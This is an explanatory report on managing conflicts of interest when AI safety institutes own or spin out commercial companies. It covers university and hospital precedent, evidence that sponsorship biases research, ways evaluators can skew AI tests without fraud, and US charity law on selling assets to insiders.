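# Managing Conflicts of Interest When Safety-Oriented Institutions Create Commercial AI Ventures

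## What a conflict of interest is when an institution owns part of a company

Universities, hospitals and nonprofit research groups often turn their research into companies, and many keep shares in those companies while still publishing in the same field. Suppose a nonprofit institute tests AI systems for safety and owns 10 percent of a company selling software that monitors AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Investors value the company at $50 million, so the institute's shares are worth $5 million. The institute is about to publish a test of that software. If publishing a bad result took a fifth off the company's value, the institute's shares would lose $1 million in value.

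The institute has a conflict of interest, which means that a secondary interest could improperly influence a judgement it must make as part of its primary duty. Its primary duty is to report accurately how well the software works, because other people will rely on the report. Its secondary interest is the $5 million. A secondary interest is not disreputable in itself. The institute may plan to spend the money on more safety research, just as a hospital may spend its income from a drug on treating patients, but the money could still bias the institute's judgement of the software.

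A conflict of interest is a situation that exists before anyone has made a decision. The institute has one on the day it schedules the test, and still has one if its staff run the test scrupulously and get the right answer. Pointing out the conflict is therefore not an accusation, and a sincere assurance that the money made no difference does not remove it. Readers cannot verify such an assurance from a favourable result, which looks the same whether the software is good or the testers chose easy scenarios and set aside one bad run as a glitch.

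US universities judge conflicts of interest by how they look to an outsider. According to COGR's *Analyzing Personal Financial and Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Academic Research Contexts* (2023), a guide from an association of more than 200 research universities and institutes, a researcher has a potential conflict when an independent observer would think that personal or family finances might influence the research. Institutions cannot eliminate every conflict and do not need to, according to the guide, but they should disclose conflicts and manage them.

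### Individual and institutional conflicts

An individual conflict belongs to a person, such as a scientist who owns shares in the maker of the drug she is testing. An institutional conflict arises from the finances of the institution, or of an official with the authority to act for it. COGR gives the example of a university that licenses a chemical compound to a drug company and then runs the clinical trials of the resulting drug. The university has a conflict even if somebody else pays for the trials. In another example, a university spends grant money at a testing laboratory that its own vice president for research owns. The vice president's financial interest is personal, but the conflict is institutional because the vice president can commit the university's resources.

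The University of Minnesota's policy *Institutional Conflict of Interest*, last amended in October 2025, defines the term more broadly. It covers teaching, outreach and the university's reputation as well as research, and it applies even when these only appear to be compromised. The situations it lists include gifts from the university's suppliers and investments in companies that do business with the university.

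What an institution owns can affect its research even though senior officials rarely handle the data. Those officials decide which laboratories get money, staff and space, and which inventions the institution licenses. COGR points out that such decisions shape both what people study and how they study it. A junior researcher who knows that the director hopes to sell the shares next spring will understand, without being told, which results would help the sale.

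Institutional conflicts are harder to deal with because the body that would normally police the conflict is the one that has it. Under the rules for grants from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a scientist must tell her university about any equity in a privately held company that relates to her work, however small the holding. A university official then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If it could, the university writes a management plan, which sets the conditions for the work to go ahead, and reports it to the NIH. This process relies on reviewers who do not share the scientist's interest, but when the university owns the shares, its reviewers are paid by the shareholder. Recusal, the withdrawal of a conflicted person from a decision, also doesn't work in its ordinary form, since an institution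 can withdraw from a study only by sending it somewhere else.

To give reviewers some independence, the University of Minnesota uses an internal panel appointed by the president or a delegate. Its voting members may include faculty, staff and people from the surrounding community. The office that commercialises inventions may have a seat but no vote. The university's investment office must consult the panel before it votes the university's shares in a company. The Board of Regents, the university's governing body, appoints a separate panel for the president's own conflicts. This is much better than leaving the matter to the licensing office, but final authority still rests with the regents, who are responsible for the finances of the institution that stands to gain. A nonprofit with thirty employees and five board members has far fewer layers of oversight to work with.

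As of March 2023, COGR found no federal requirement for an institutional conflict-of-interest policy except in purchasing and contracting. Many universities adopted such policies after Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer in a gene therapy trial, died in 1999. COGR's account of the case lists both individual and institutional conflicts among the contributing factors. The main body that accredits programmes for protecting human research subjects now requires an institutional policy.

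### The Bayh-Dole Act and the rise of university shareholdings

Universities hold these interests on a large scale partly because of a change in patent law. Before 1980 the US government generally kept the rights to inventions from research it funded. According to the National Research Council's *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest* (2011), it had accumulated about 30,000 patents, and companies had licensed only about 5 percent of them. A few universities had agreements with the NIH and the National Science Foundation that let them keep their inventions. Otherwise, universities had to ask each agency for the rights, often case by case.

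The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 replaced this with a single rule that lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep title to what they invent with federal money. *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, sets out what they must do in return. The institution must disclose an invention to the funding agency within two months of hearing of it from the inventor, decide within two years whether to keep title, and then apply for a patent and try to commercialise the invention. The government keeps a free licence for its own use. If the institution misses the deadlines, the agency can take title.

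In 2011 the Supreme Court held, in a dispute between Stanford University and the diagnostics company Roche, that the Act does not automatically give universities ownership of inventions. An invention belongs first to the inventor, and an employer needs a contract to acquire it. Stanford's contract with one researcher said he would "agree to assign" his inventions. He later signed a visitor's form at another company that said "do hereby assign", and that wording gave Roche, which had bought the company's rights, a claim to co-own the patents. Any institution that expects to own what its staff create also depends on the wording of its contracts.

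The Act also requires universities to share royalties with inventors, though it sets no percentage, and to spend what remains after expenses on research or education. Contreras (2022), in *Academic Technology Transfer*, describes how Stanford divides its licence income after patenting costs: 15 percent goes to the licensing office, and the inventors, their departments and the university split the rest equally. If $1 million remained after those costs, the inventors would receive about $283,000 and Stanford, including the department and licensing office, about $717,000. Rice University gives its inventors 37.5 percent. Whatever the split, a single licence creates both an individual and an institutional conflict, because the scientist, the head of department and the licensing office all gain if the invention does well.

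According to the National Research Council, few people in 1980 worried about what ownership would do to the culture of universities. Critics of the bill complained instead that taxpayers would pay twice, once for the research and again for the product. Worries about secrecy, delayed publication and research chosen for its financial prospects came later.

Licensing offices spread in the same period, although the Act does not account for all of this growth, which had already begun. According to AUTM, the professional association for university licensing staff, programmes began in 1940 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 1970 at Stanford, but in 1986 at the Mayo foundation, 1989 at the Cleveland Clinic and 1991 at Boston Children's Hospital.

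At first these offices mostly sold licences for fees and royalties, a practice that FindLaw, a legal information site, dates to the early 1980s. They began taking shares as an alternative because new companies have little cash. Georgia Tech states in its conflict policy that its research corporation often takes equity in place of royalties or other licence fees. By 2002 taking equity was common enough for *Equity and the technology transfer strategies of American research universities* (Feldman, Feller and colleagues, 2002) to document its rise through a national survey. In 2016, TechNewsLit reported, nearly 500 of 1,024 new companies built on institutions' research gave those institutions equity. According to the 2002 paper, shares not only bring in revenue but also align the interests of the university, the company and the faculty. Anyone worried about the independence of research would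 see that alignment as the problem.

Equity also changes the timing of the conflict. A running royalty pays out as customers buy the product, so a drug that fails in use soon stops earning. Shares pay out when their owner sells them, and Georgia Tech warns that this may happen before the product reaches the market. At that stage the share price depends on what investors expect, and a published finding from a respected laboratory helps shape their expectations.

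Many start-ups now come out of universities. AUTM counted 1,095 new ones for 2025, according to Agarwal's *From Lab to Marketplace*. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impact of the Bayh-Dole Act and Academic Technology Transfer* (2026), a leaflet from a group that campaigns for the Act, reports 10,277 licences and options for that year and more than 21,000 start-ups since 1996. Official figures go up only to 2024. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) reports that there were 962 university start-ups that year, down from a peak of 1,119 in 2020, and that such companies make up less than 0.2 percent of new US firms.

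Income from selling shares varies widely from year to year. AUTM's *US Licensing Survey* for 2021 recorded nearly $500 million, more than double the year before. AUTM (2025) reported that equity sales rose 25 percent in 2024 while running royalties fell 40 percent, a drop the presenter attributed largely to the end of unusual income from the Covid years. Licensing income is also very unevenly distributed. In 2022, one institution received almost 30 percent of the $3.8 billion that all of AUTM's respondents earned from licensing. Many inventions earn nothing. GAO found that institutions and companies declined to keep 21 percent of the federally funded inventions they disclosed from 2020 to 2024, usually because they saw little commercial potential. A typical institution may therefore have little at stake in most of its research and a great deal at stake in one or two companies, so its policy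 needs a way to identify those companies.

### How AI safety organisations acquire companies

AI safety organisations come to have commercial affiliates, meaning companies tied to them by ownership, shared leadership or a continuing contract, in three ways.

A nonprofit can own all or part of a company, as the OpenAI Foundation owns part of the company that makes ChatGPT. This is closest to the university case, because an organisation with a duty to the public owns shares in a separate one that earns the profits. But a university also has tuition, grants and an endowment, whereas nearly all of a nonprofit's wealth may be in a single company.

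An organisation can also become a company itself, as did Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. No separate parent then remains to hold shares or to object. The conflict is now within the company, because the people who publish the findings work for the business that the findings help or harm, and some of them may own part of it. Outsiders may still place the trust in the company that it earned as a nonprofit.

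Staff can also leave and found a company, as several researchers from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, did in 2025 when they started Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents. In such cases the institution may own no part of the company. A university scientist who wants to use a patented invention usually needs a licence from the university, which can ask for shares in return. But much of what an AI safety group produces is code, test methods and know-how, and staff take their know-how with them when they leave. Whether a conflict remains depends on what ties continue after the departure, such as a board member's investment in the new company or a contract under which the institution buys its services.

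### What carries over from hospitals

Hospitals that test medical products are the nearest precedent for AI safety organisations. Both produce findings that outsiders trust but mostly cannot check. Both also have privileged access. A hospital has patients and their records, and an AI evaluator may get to examine a model before its release and see confidential details of how the developer built it. An affiliate could use that access to design products or win customers. Both kinds of institution may also hold equity whose price moves with what they publish. AI safety organisations can therefore learn from hospitals' record on disclosure, recusal and outside review.

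Medical research has a safeguard that AI testing usually lacks. Before a hospital tests a drug on patients, an institutional review board must weigh the risks to them and approve the study. The federal rules behind these boards do not explicitly mention financial conflicts, but COGR argues that their requirements to minimise risk and avoid undue influence cover the institution's conflicts as well as the researcher's. A test of an AI model usually has no human participants, so it does not need such a board's approval. If the test is too lenient, the harm falls later on users and bystanders who were never asked for their consent.

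A company that sells safety testing to the developers of the most advanced AI models also has only a handful of possible customers, whereas a successful drug has thousands of prescribers. Suppose the company has four customers of equal size. If its parent institute publishes a damaging report on one of them and that customer leaves, the company loses a quarter of its revenue, even though the report never mentioned the company's product. A policy that covers only research on products the affiliate sells would miss this conflict.

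The value of a stake can also rise very fast. Investors valued the AI developer Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. Most companies' valuations will not rise this quickly, but a stake that looked trivial when a board approved it could be worth more than the institute's annual budget before the next yearly disclosure form is due.

Most of the legal rules on university conflicts of interest apply only to federally funded research. The National Research Council points out that the Bayh-Dole Act does not cover research funded by philanthropists, companies or the institutions themselves, and donors fund much of AI safety research. An institute funded entirely by donations has no duty under the Act to share royalties with its inventors, spend the rest on research, or report its inventions. The Public Health Service rules on researchers' shareholdings do not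 apply to it either, because they cover only research which that agency funds. The remaining rules are more limited. COGR notes that the Internal Revenue Service suggests that nonprofits adopt a conflict policy for dealings with their own directors and officers, and that many states have similar laws. Where the Act does not apply, universities have often chosen to use one ownership policy for all research, whatever the source of the funds. An AI safety institute could do the same, and its donors could make this a condition of their grants.

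## How much financial ties change research

The more that money influences what researchers report, the stricter a conflict-of-interest policy needs to be. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where investigators have compared studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. There is less research on scientists who own or found companies, and very little on shares held by research institutions.

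### Company sponsorship and favourable conclusions

*Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) reviewed 37 English-language studies from 1980 to 2002 with original quantitative data on financial relationships among companies, scientists and universities. Eight of these, covering 1,140 pieces of original research, compared the conclusions of research with and without industry sponsorship. In the pooled results, the odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.60 times as high when industry had sponsored the research (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91).

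The figure of 3.6 compares odds, which are the number of favourable conclusions divided by the number of unfavourable ones. If half of the unsponsored studies favoured the product, their odds would be 1. Odds of 3.6 would then mean that 78 percent of the sponsored studies favoured it, which is not 3.6 times as many.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a later and larger review, found a smaller gap. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, and drew on 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports risk ratios, which compare percentages directly. Sponsored studies reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often as the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers), so if half of the other studies favoured the product, about 67 percent of the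 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). For harms the ratio was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have pushed reported harms in either direction.

The efficacy estimate has been stable. AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, which summarizes the previous version of the review for family doctors, gives a ratio of 1.24 from 14 papers covering 1,588 studies. The 2017 review includes nothing published after mid-2015, but it remains the standard reference. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, still uses its figure of 1.34.

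Checking a study's methods may not catch this bias. Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies were no worse than others at randomising patients, concealing who would get which treatment, following patients up or reporting all their outcomes. They were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). A separate Cochrane review found something similar in systematic reviews, which pool other people's studies. Reviews with financial conflicts reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as those without (risk ratio 1.98, from seven studies), although two studies that compared the actual results found no evidence of a difference. Two studies is not many, but it looks as if money has at least part of its effect when authors interpret their results.

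None of these comparisons is an experiment, so some of the gap could reflect better products. A company chooses which products to test and may pay for large trials only when it expects success. Lundh and colleagues still conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable findings. The poor match between results and conclusions supports their view, since better drugs would not explain it.

Some studies find no effect. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, found positive main outcomes in 46.9 percent of industry-funded trials and 37.3 percent of unfunded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio of these figures, 1.26, is almost exactly the Cochrane ratio for efficacy, so the review is weak evidence against an effect of the usual size. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological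 Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, an analysis of cardiovascular trials, found practically no difference between the benefits reported by industry-funded trials and by others, with a ratio of 1.01. But industry had funded 88 percent of the trials, which left few to compare them with, and the paper warns that it may have missed an association. For *Conflict of Interest in Spine Research Reporting*, reviewers who did not know about the authors' finances rated abstracts, and their ratings of the findings did not correlate with the conflicts the authors had disclosed. That study relied on self-reported payments and on abstracts alone. Together these papers suggest that the effect varies by field and may be small in some.

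### How common the ties are

Bekelman, Li and Gross also estimated that about a quarter of biomedical investigators had industry affiliations, and that roughly two thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research there. Ties can be much more common in commercially important trials. In *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting*, Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte examined 25 late-stage trials of a class of cancer immunotherapies and found financial ties to the drugs' manufacturers for 528 of 656 author entries (80.5 percent), counting research funding, personal payments and shares.

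Campbell and colleagues surveyed department chairs at 125 US medical schools and the 15 largest independent teaching hospitals, and published the results in JAMA in 2007. Of 688 eligible chairs, 459 replied, according to HealthDay's *U.S. Medical Schools, Drug Makers Share Strong Ties*. Harvard Gazette's *Study probes academic, industry relationships* (2007) reports that 67 percent of departments and 60 percent of chairs had some relationship with industry. Many chairs did much more than advise companies. According to *Corporations and Med Schools Have Cozy Relationship*, a trade-press summary, 11 percent served on a company's board, 9 percent were founders and 7 percent were officers or executives.

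The survey covered chairs' relationships and opinions but not what their departments published, so it could not show whether these ties changed any research. The chairs thought large grants and grants restricted to a particular purpose threatened independence more than small or unrestricted ones. More than half of those with industry relationships thought these had helped their own department's teaching, though they had some reason to want to believe this.

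### Secrecy and withheld data

David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 life scientists at US universities in the mid-1990s. About a fifth had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, for reasons that included filing patents and slowing the spread of unwelcome findings. About 9 percent had refused to share results with another university scientist. Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding was not widespread, but that it was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty. This finding is one of the closest to the case of a spinout because it concerns scientists who commercialise their own work. However, it cannot show whether running a business makes scientists withhold results or whether those who start businesses are already more likely to do so.

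A few refusals can affect many people. HealthDay's *Selfish Science* (2002) reported on a later survey of genetics researchers by Campbell and others. Almost half said that fellow scientists had at some time denied them data or other information, even though scientists met about 90 percent of requests. Some of those refused could not confirm published work. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* surveyed 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the life sciences in 2003, with a comparison group in computer science and chemical engineering, and found that 23 percent had been refused data, materials or programming behind a published paper. Rivalry between laboratories accounts for some of these refusals, so the figures are an upper limit on what commerce could have caused.

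### Whether commercial work reduces research

Scientists who commercialise their work might do less science. Two well-known studies of US life scientists suggest different answers. In one, published in 2009, Azoulay, Ding and Stuart followed the careers of 3,862 academics. They weighted their comparison because productive scientists are more likely to patent in the first place, and still found that patenting was associated with more publications. They also found signs that scientists who patented moved towards questions of commercial interest, so the number of papers can rise while their subject changes.

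Toole and Czarnitzki (2010) studied scientists who had made a much deeper commitment by starting or joining companies. They identified these scientists from the records of a federal grant programme for small businesses and compared them with randomly selected peers. The scientists' academic output fell after they moved into commercial work, and the economists estimated that the total loss to university research was large enough to matter.

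The results are compatible if commercial work reduces research mainly by taking up scientists' time. A patent application takes some of a scientist's attention for a few months, while a company can take most of it for years. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites an Italian study that found a similar pattern for industry funding, in which output rose with funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. An AI safety institute with thirty employees has more reason to worry about this than a university. If three of its best researchers spend most of their time on an affiliate, the institute loses most of the work of a tenth of its staff, even if every paper it still publishes is impeccable.

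### Industry ties in AI research

AI research has closer ties to industry than most sciences do. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, and found that 27.65 percent had at least one author with a company affiliation. By 2024 the share was more than a third. The field's main professional body did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

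Industry ties appear less common when measured by funding rather than affiliation. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) draws on the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12 percent were highly cited, against 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Citations measure how much attention research receives, not whether it is biased, and companies may just be good at picking strong researchers.

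Authors often fail to disclose their ties to industry. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for funding, collaboration or employment linking the authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within each journal's required disclosure period. They found such ties for 49 percent of the papers, but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one of these ties. They estimated that only about one paper in five was independent of industry when editors and reviewers were also considered. Their method could not detect share ownership, board membership or consulting, so ties are probably more common than these figures show.

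Few studies of AI compare findings by funding source. One exception is *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis of software that detects broken bones in medical images. The software caught 94 percent of fractures in four industry-funded studies, compared with 89 percent in eleven other studies. It also correctly cleared fewer patients without fractures, 86 percent compared with 90 percent. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain both differences. Both would also be expected if the funded studies had used a lower threshold for flagging fractures, which catches more of them but produces more false alarms. A company could then make its software appear better, without improving it, by advertising only the percentage of fractures caught.

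Independent tests are scarce even for AI products on sale to hospitals. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 36 AI products for analysing images of the eye and 131 studies of them. Only 38 percent of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and 8 percent compared two or more products directly. Seven of the products had no published peer-reviewed evidence.

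### How bias enters without fraud

A researcher can report every number truthfully and still produce a misleading study, because the numbers depend on many earlier choices. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, a review of current practice, cites studies linking financial conflicts to favourable comparators, selective outcomes, conclusions that do not fit the results, and unpublished trials. Each has an equivalent in AI testing.

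Financial ties can influence which questions get studied. A drug company has more reason to ask whether its drug works than whether exercise works better. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. They could not tell whether companies had changed scientists' interests or had supported scientists whose interests already suited them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers, selected from 9,439 papers by five large AI companies and six US universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with risks that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice. The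 universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6 percent, so commercial incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

An evaluator chooses the question mostly by choosing the tasks. Suppose the institute that owns 10 percent of a monitoring company tests the company's software on 100 recorded attempts by AI agents to misbehave. If 80 of them are crude attempts to delete files and 20 are slow and well hidden, the software may catch 85. If the proportions are reversed, it may catch 50. Both tests would be honest, and a tester could defend either choice of tasks.

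**The comparator.** A new drug looks better against a placebo, or a poor dose of its rival, than against the best available treatment. A new monitor looks better against last year's product running on default settings. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. The developers had rerun the competing models under a single set-up in only eight. In 22, they had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports, which may have used different conditions. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, because a developer can't always run a rival's model. But when the copied scores differ from the developer's own, a reader can't tell whether the models or the tests caused the difference.

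**The outcome measure.** A trial that records twelve outcomes gives its authors twelve chances to find a favorable result. AI developers can also vary the model they test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the version Meta entered on a popular public leaderboard had been tuned for conversational style and differed substantially from the one it released. The same report notes that outside evaluators often get much lower scores than developers do.

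Elicitation, the work of getting an AI model to show what it can do, has no exact counterpart in medical trials. Testers write better prompts, supply tools and allow more attempts. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of completing it at least once in 20. Without misreporting anything, a tester can stop after one attempt to make a model look safe, or allow 20 to make a rival's model look dangerous.

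Testers' effort also inflates scores for products that are supposed to work well. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of tools for identifying fungal infections of the skin, hair and nails, points out that developers operate their own tools with a skill that ordinary clinicians lack. Their tests therefore show the tool at its best, and errors reappear when somebody else uses it. An institute whose staff helped build an affiliate's software would have the same advantage when testing it, and would probably not give a competitor's product as much care.

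Someone has to decide what score counts as passing a safety test. If a model completes 18 of 50 dangerous tasks, or 36 percent, an evaluator who set the danger threshold at 30 percent must report a serious risk, while one who set it at 40 percent can report that the model stayed below the threshold. There is often no established scientific basis for choosing between the two, so an evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing the score can find a respectable reason for either.

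Researchers who check their results as data comes in can stop when they like what they see. If two monitors perform equally well, and a tester applies a standard 5 percent significance test after each of five equal batches of tasks, stopping as soon as either one seems better, the chance of finding a difference that does not exist rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Rerunning a test after a disappointing score and keeping the better result has a similar effect.

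*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market in which each developer publishes the highest score it has obtained so far. The simulation is useful for generating hypotheses, but it doesn't measure how much this practice inflates scores in reality. Random variation alone can inflate them. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model with a true score of 60 percent, and random variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 27 will score about 64 percent on average.

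**Publication.** The last choice is whether to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in an earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), that most findings about harm from technology remain hidden as trade secrets. They suggested registering studies in advance, which would at least show how many are never published. An institute could run 20 tests of its affiliate's software and publish only the 12 favorable results without stating anything false. It may not even have decided to suppress the other eight, since researchers tend to recheck disappointing results more often than favorable ones.

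### From sponsorship to shares

The figures from medicine do not apply directly to an institution that owns shares. A company that pays for a trial usually chooses the product, and may also help design the study and interpret the data. A university that holds shares in the company may do none of these things, and the scientist running the trial may gain nothing if the shares rise. The risk ratio of 1.34 could therefore overstate the effect of an institution owning shares.

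Evidence from sponsored studies could also understate the effect of owning shares. Sponsorship ends with the study, but an institution may hold shares for a decade, which gives it an interest in everything it publishes about the company and its competitors. The institution can also promote a scientist or close her laboratory, which an outside sponsor can't do. Share ownership and sponsorship often occur together. The two thirds of institutions that Bekelman, Li and Gross counted owned shares in companies that were also paying for research on their premises.

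The nearest medical parallel to a spinout may be a surgical device tested by its inventors. *Safety and Effectiveness of Ultrasound-Guided Carpal Tunnel Release*, a review of a technique for relieving a trapped nerve in the wrist, found that six research teams produced at least 15 of the 28 studies, and that authors disclosed ties to manufacturers in 17. Some authors held equity. Several versions of the technique have been tested almost entirely by the teams that devised them, so the review can't show how much the ties affected the results.

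A direct study would compare universities' trials of products in which they hold shares with trials of the same products run elsewhere. None of the studies described here made that comparison. Until one does, it is reasonable to expect some bias from institutional equity, mostly in how researchers design tests and interpret results, but nobody can reliably estimate its size.

Even a modest bias would do more damage in AI testing than in medicine. Several groups may run trials of the same drug, and a later review can compare the trials with financial ties to those without. An AI evaluator with access to a model before its release may be the only outsider to test that version, and the developer may replace it before anyone else can repeat the work.

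## Choosing the legal form of the spinout and pricing what it takes

Nobody yet knows how much bias an institution's shares cause, so the best time to limit the conflict is before the company exists. The institution can keep the work in-house and charge for it, license it to an independent company, create a subsidiary, turn the whole organisation into a company, or let staff leave and start their own. These options differ in who owns the product, who can invest in it, and whose researchers have a reason to favour it.

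### Five legal forms

A nonprofit that charges fees for its services has no shareholders. It may still want to please its customers, but no one on its staff gets rich if a test comes out well. Its main drawback is that it can't sell shares, so it must pay for growth out of fees, grants and loans.

Tax law also limits how far a charity can go in this direction. The Internal Revenue Service's guide for examiners, *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), lists a ruling in which a nonprofit that mainly tested drugs for commercial manufacturers did not qualify for tax exemption because it served those companies more than the public. An AI evaluator that mostly runs confidential tests for developers could face the same objection. Its case for exemption is stronger if it publishes its methods and results.

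Even a charity that keeps its exemption owes corporate tax, currently 21 percent, on profits from any business it regularly runs that is not substantially related to its charitable purpose. On $300,000 of such profit, it would owe about $63,000. Universities and hospitals don't pay this tax on income from research. Other nonprofits get this exemption only if they exist mainly to do fundamental research and make the results freely available. Royalties and dividends are usually exempt, which is one reason to move a product into a separate company.

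Universities usually license their inventions to a company. The university keeps ownership, and it can set milestones and end the licence if the company does nothing with the invention. Other people run the company, so the university's conflict comes only from what it earns from the licence. Licensing works best for patents and is less useful for an AI safety group's know-how and published code, which a company can often use for free. The group could license a secret set of test tasks, but the tasks would lose their value as a test if a developer trained a model on them.

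A subsidiary leaves both control and future profits with the charity. OpenAI describes its structure this way, with a nonprofit foundation controlling a for-profit company that shares its mission. This form creates the largest institutional conflict, because the board that oversees the research also controls the company and depends on it for money. The charity's control can also weaken as the company sells shares to investors.

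An organisation can instead convert into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's nonprofit board, said that a PBC "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission", according to Fortune (2025). Nobody owns a charity, so it can't issue shares to its founders. In practice a new company buys the charity's assets and hires its staff. The team stays together and can raise money from investors, but no separate institution remains to oversee it. The legal duty to the mission is also weak. In Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, only shareholders, not donors or the public, can sue to enforce it, and they generally need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares.

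If staff leave to start a company and the institution keeps no shares in it, contracts with it or directors in common, the institution has no financial reason to favour the company in its later research. But the institution also gets nothing for the skills it paid the staff to develop, and it may lose its best people. The separation is less clean if staff take code they wrote on the institution's payroll, because the institution has then given away an asset, and charity law applies to that as it would to a sale.

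A licence or a clean departure is usually the better choice for an institution whose main asset is its reputation for honest testing. A subsidiary or a conversion makes more sense when the product can't succeed without the researchers, but either one needs much stronger safeguards.

### What charity law requires

Charities, universities and most US research institutes are exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and must use their assets for public purposes. They may sell those assets to a company, even one their founders own, but may not sell them to insiders for less than fair market value.

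Private inurement occurs when an insider takes a charity's earnings or assets for personal gain. Founders, directors and key employees can all be insiders, and courts look at who controls the charity rather than at job titles. Insiders may receive reasonable pay and buy things from the charity at a fair price, but a charity can lose its exemption over any inurement, however good its work. According to the IRS guide, a sale can count as inurement even if the charity ends up profiting from it. The test is whether the people in control protected the charity's interests at every stage and dealt with insiders as they would have with strangers.

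Private benefit is broader because it includes gains to outsiders. The law allows it when it is a necessary by-product of a public benefit and small by comparison. The IRS allowed a charity to preserve a public lake even though lakefront property owners gained, because nobody could improve the lake without helping them. It objected to a gallery that sold local artists' work and gave the artists 90 percent of the price. A safety institute that publishes a new way to monitor AI agents will help every company that sells monitors, much as the lake charity helped property owners. An institute that spends most of its budget improving one company's monitor is closer to the gallery.

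Until 1996 the IRS could respond to inurement only by revoking the charity's exemption, which punished the charity for what the insider had taken. Congress then created a tax on excess benefit transactions, in which a charity gives an insider more than it gets in return. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* sets out the rates. Suppose an institute sells software worth $3 million for $1 million to a company in which its founder holds 60 percent of the votes. The company counts as an insider because the founder is one and controls more than 35 percent of it. It owes a 25 percent tax on the $2 million excess benefit, or $500,000, and must also repay the $2 million. If it fails to repay in time, it owes another 200 percent, or $4 million. Directors who knowingly approved the sale may owe 10 percent of the excess benefit, up to $20,000 for the transaction.

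The founder can't avoid the rule by resigning shortly before the sale, because it covers anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years. The company also can't repay with an IOU. If it has no cash, it can return the software with the charity's agreement, but it gets credit only for the software's value on the day of the sale or its value on the day of return, whichever is lower. Private foundations are not subject to this tax but face separate restrictions on dealing with insiders.

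A charity can protect a sale by following a procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). If it does so, the IRS must presume that the price was fair unless it finds enough evidence to undermine the data behind the price. The procedure has three requirements:

- **Independent approval.** A board or committee must approve the terms in advance, and none of its members may have a conflict. A member has one if she or her family would gain from the sale, if someone who would gain controls her job or pay, or if she is trading her approval for someone else's. A conflicted director may answer questions but must leave before the debate and the vote.
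- **Comparable data.** The directors must rely on suitable evidence of value, such as a current independent appraisal or offers from open bidding.
- **A written record.** The record must include the terms, the date, who attended the debate, who voted, what data they used and how they obtained it. It must also cover anything a conflicted director did about the sale. The directors have 60 days from their final action or until their next meeting, whichever is later.

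Skipping these steps does not break the law, but the charity loses the presumption and must defend the price on the facts. The steps cost little compared with the possible taxes, so a board that skips them should have a good explanation.

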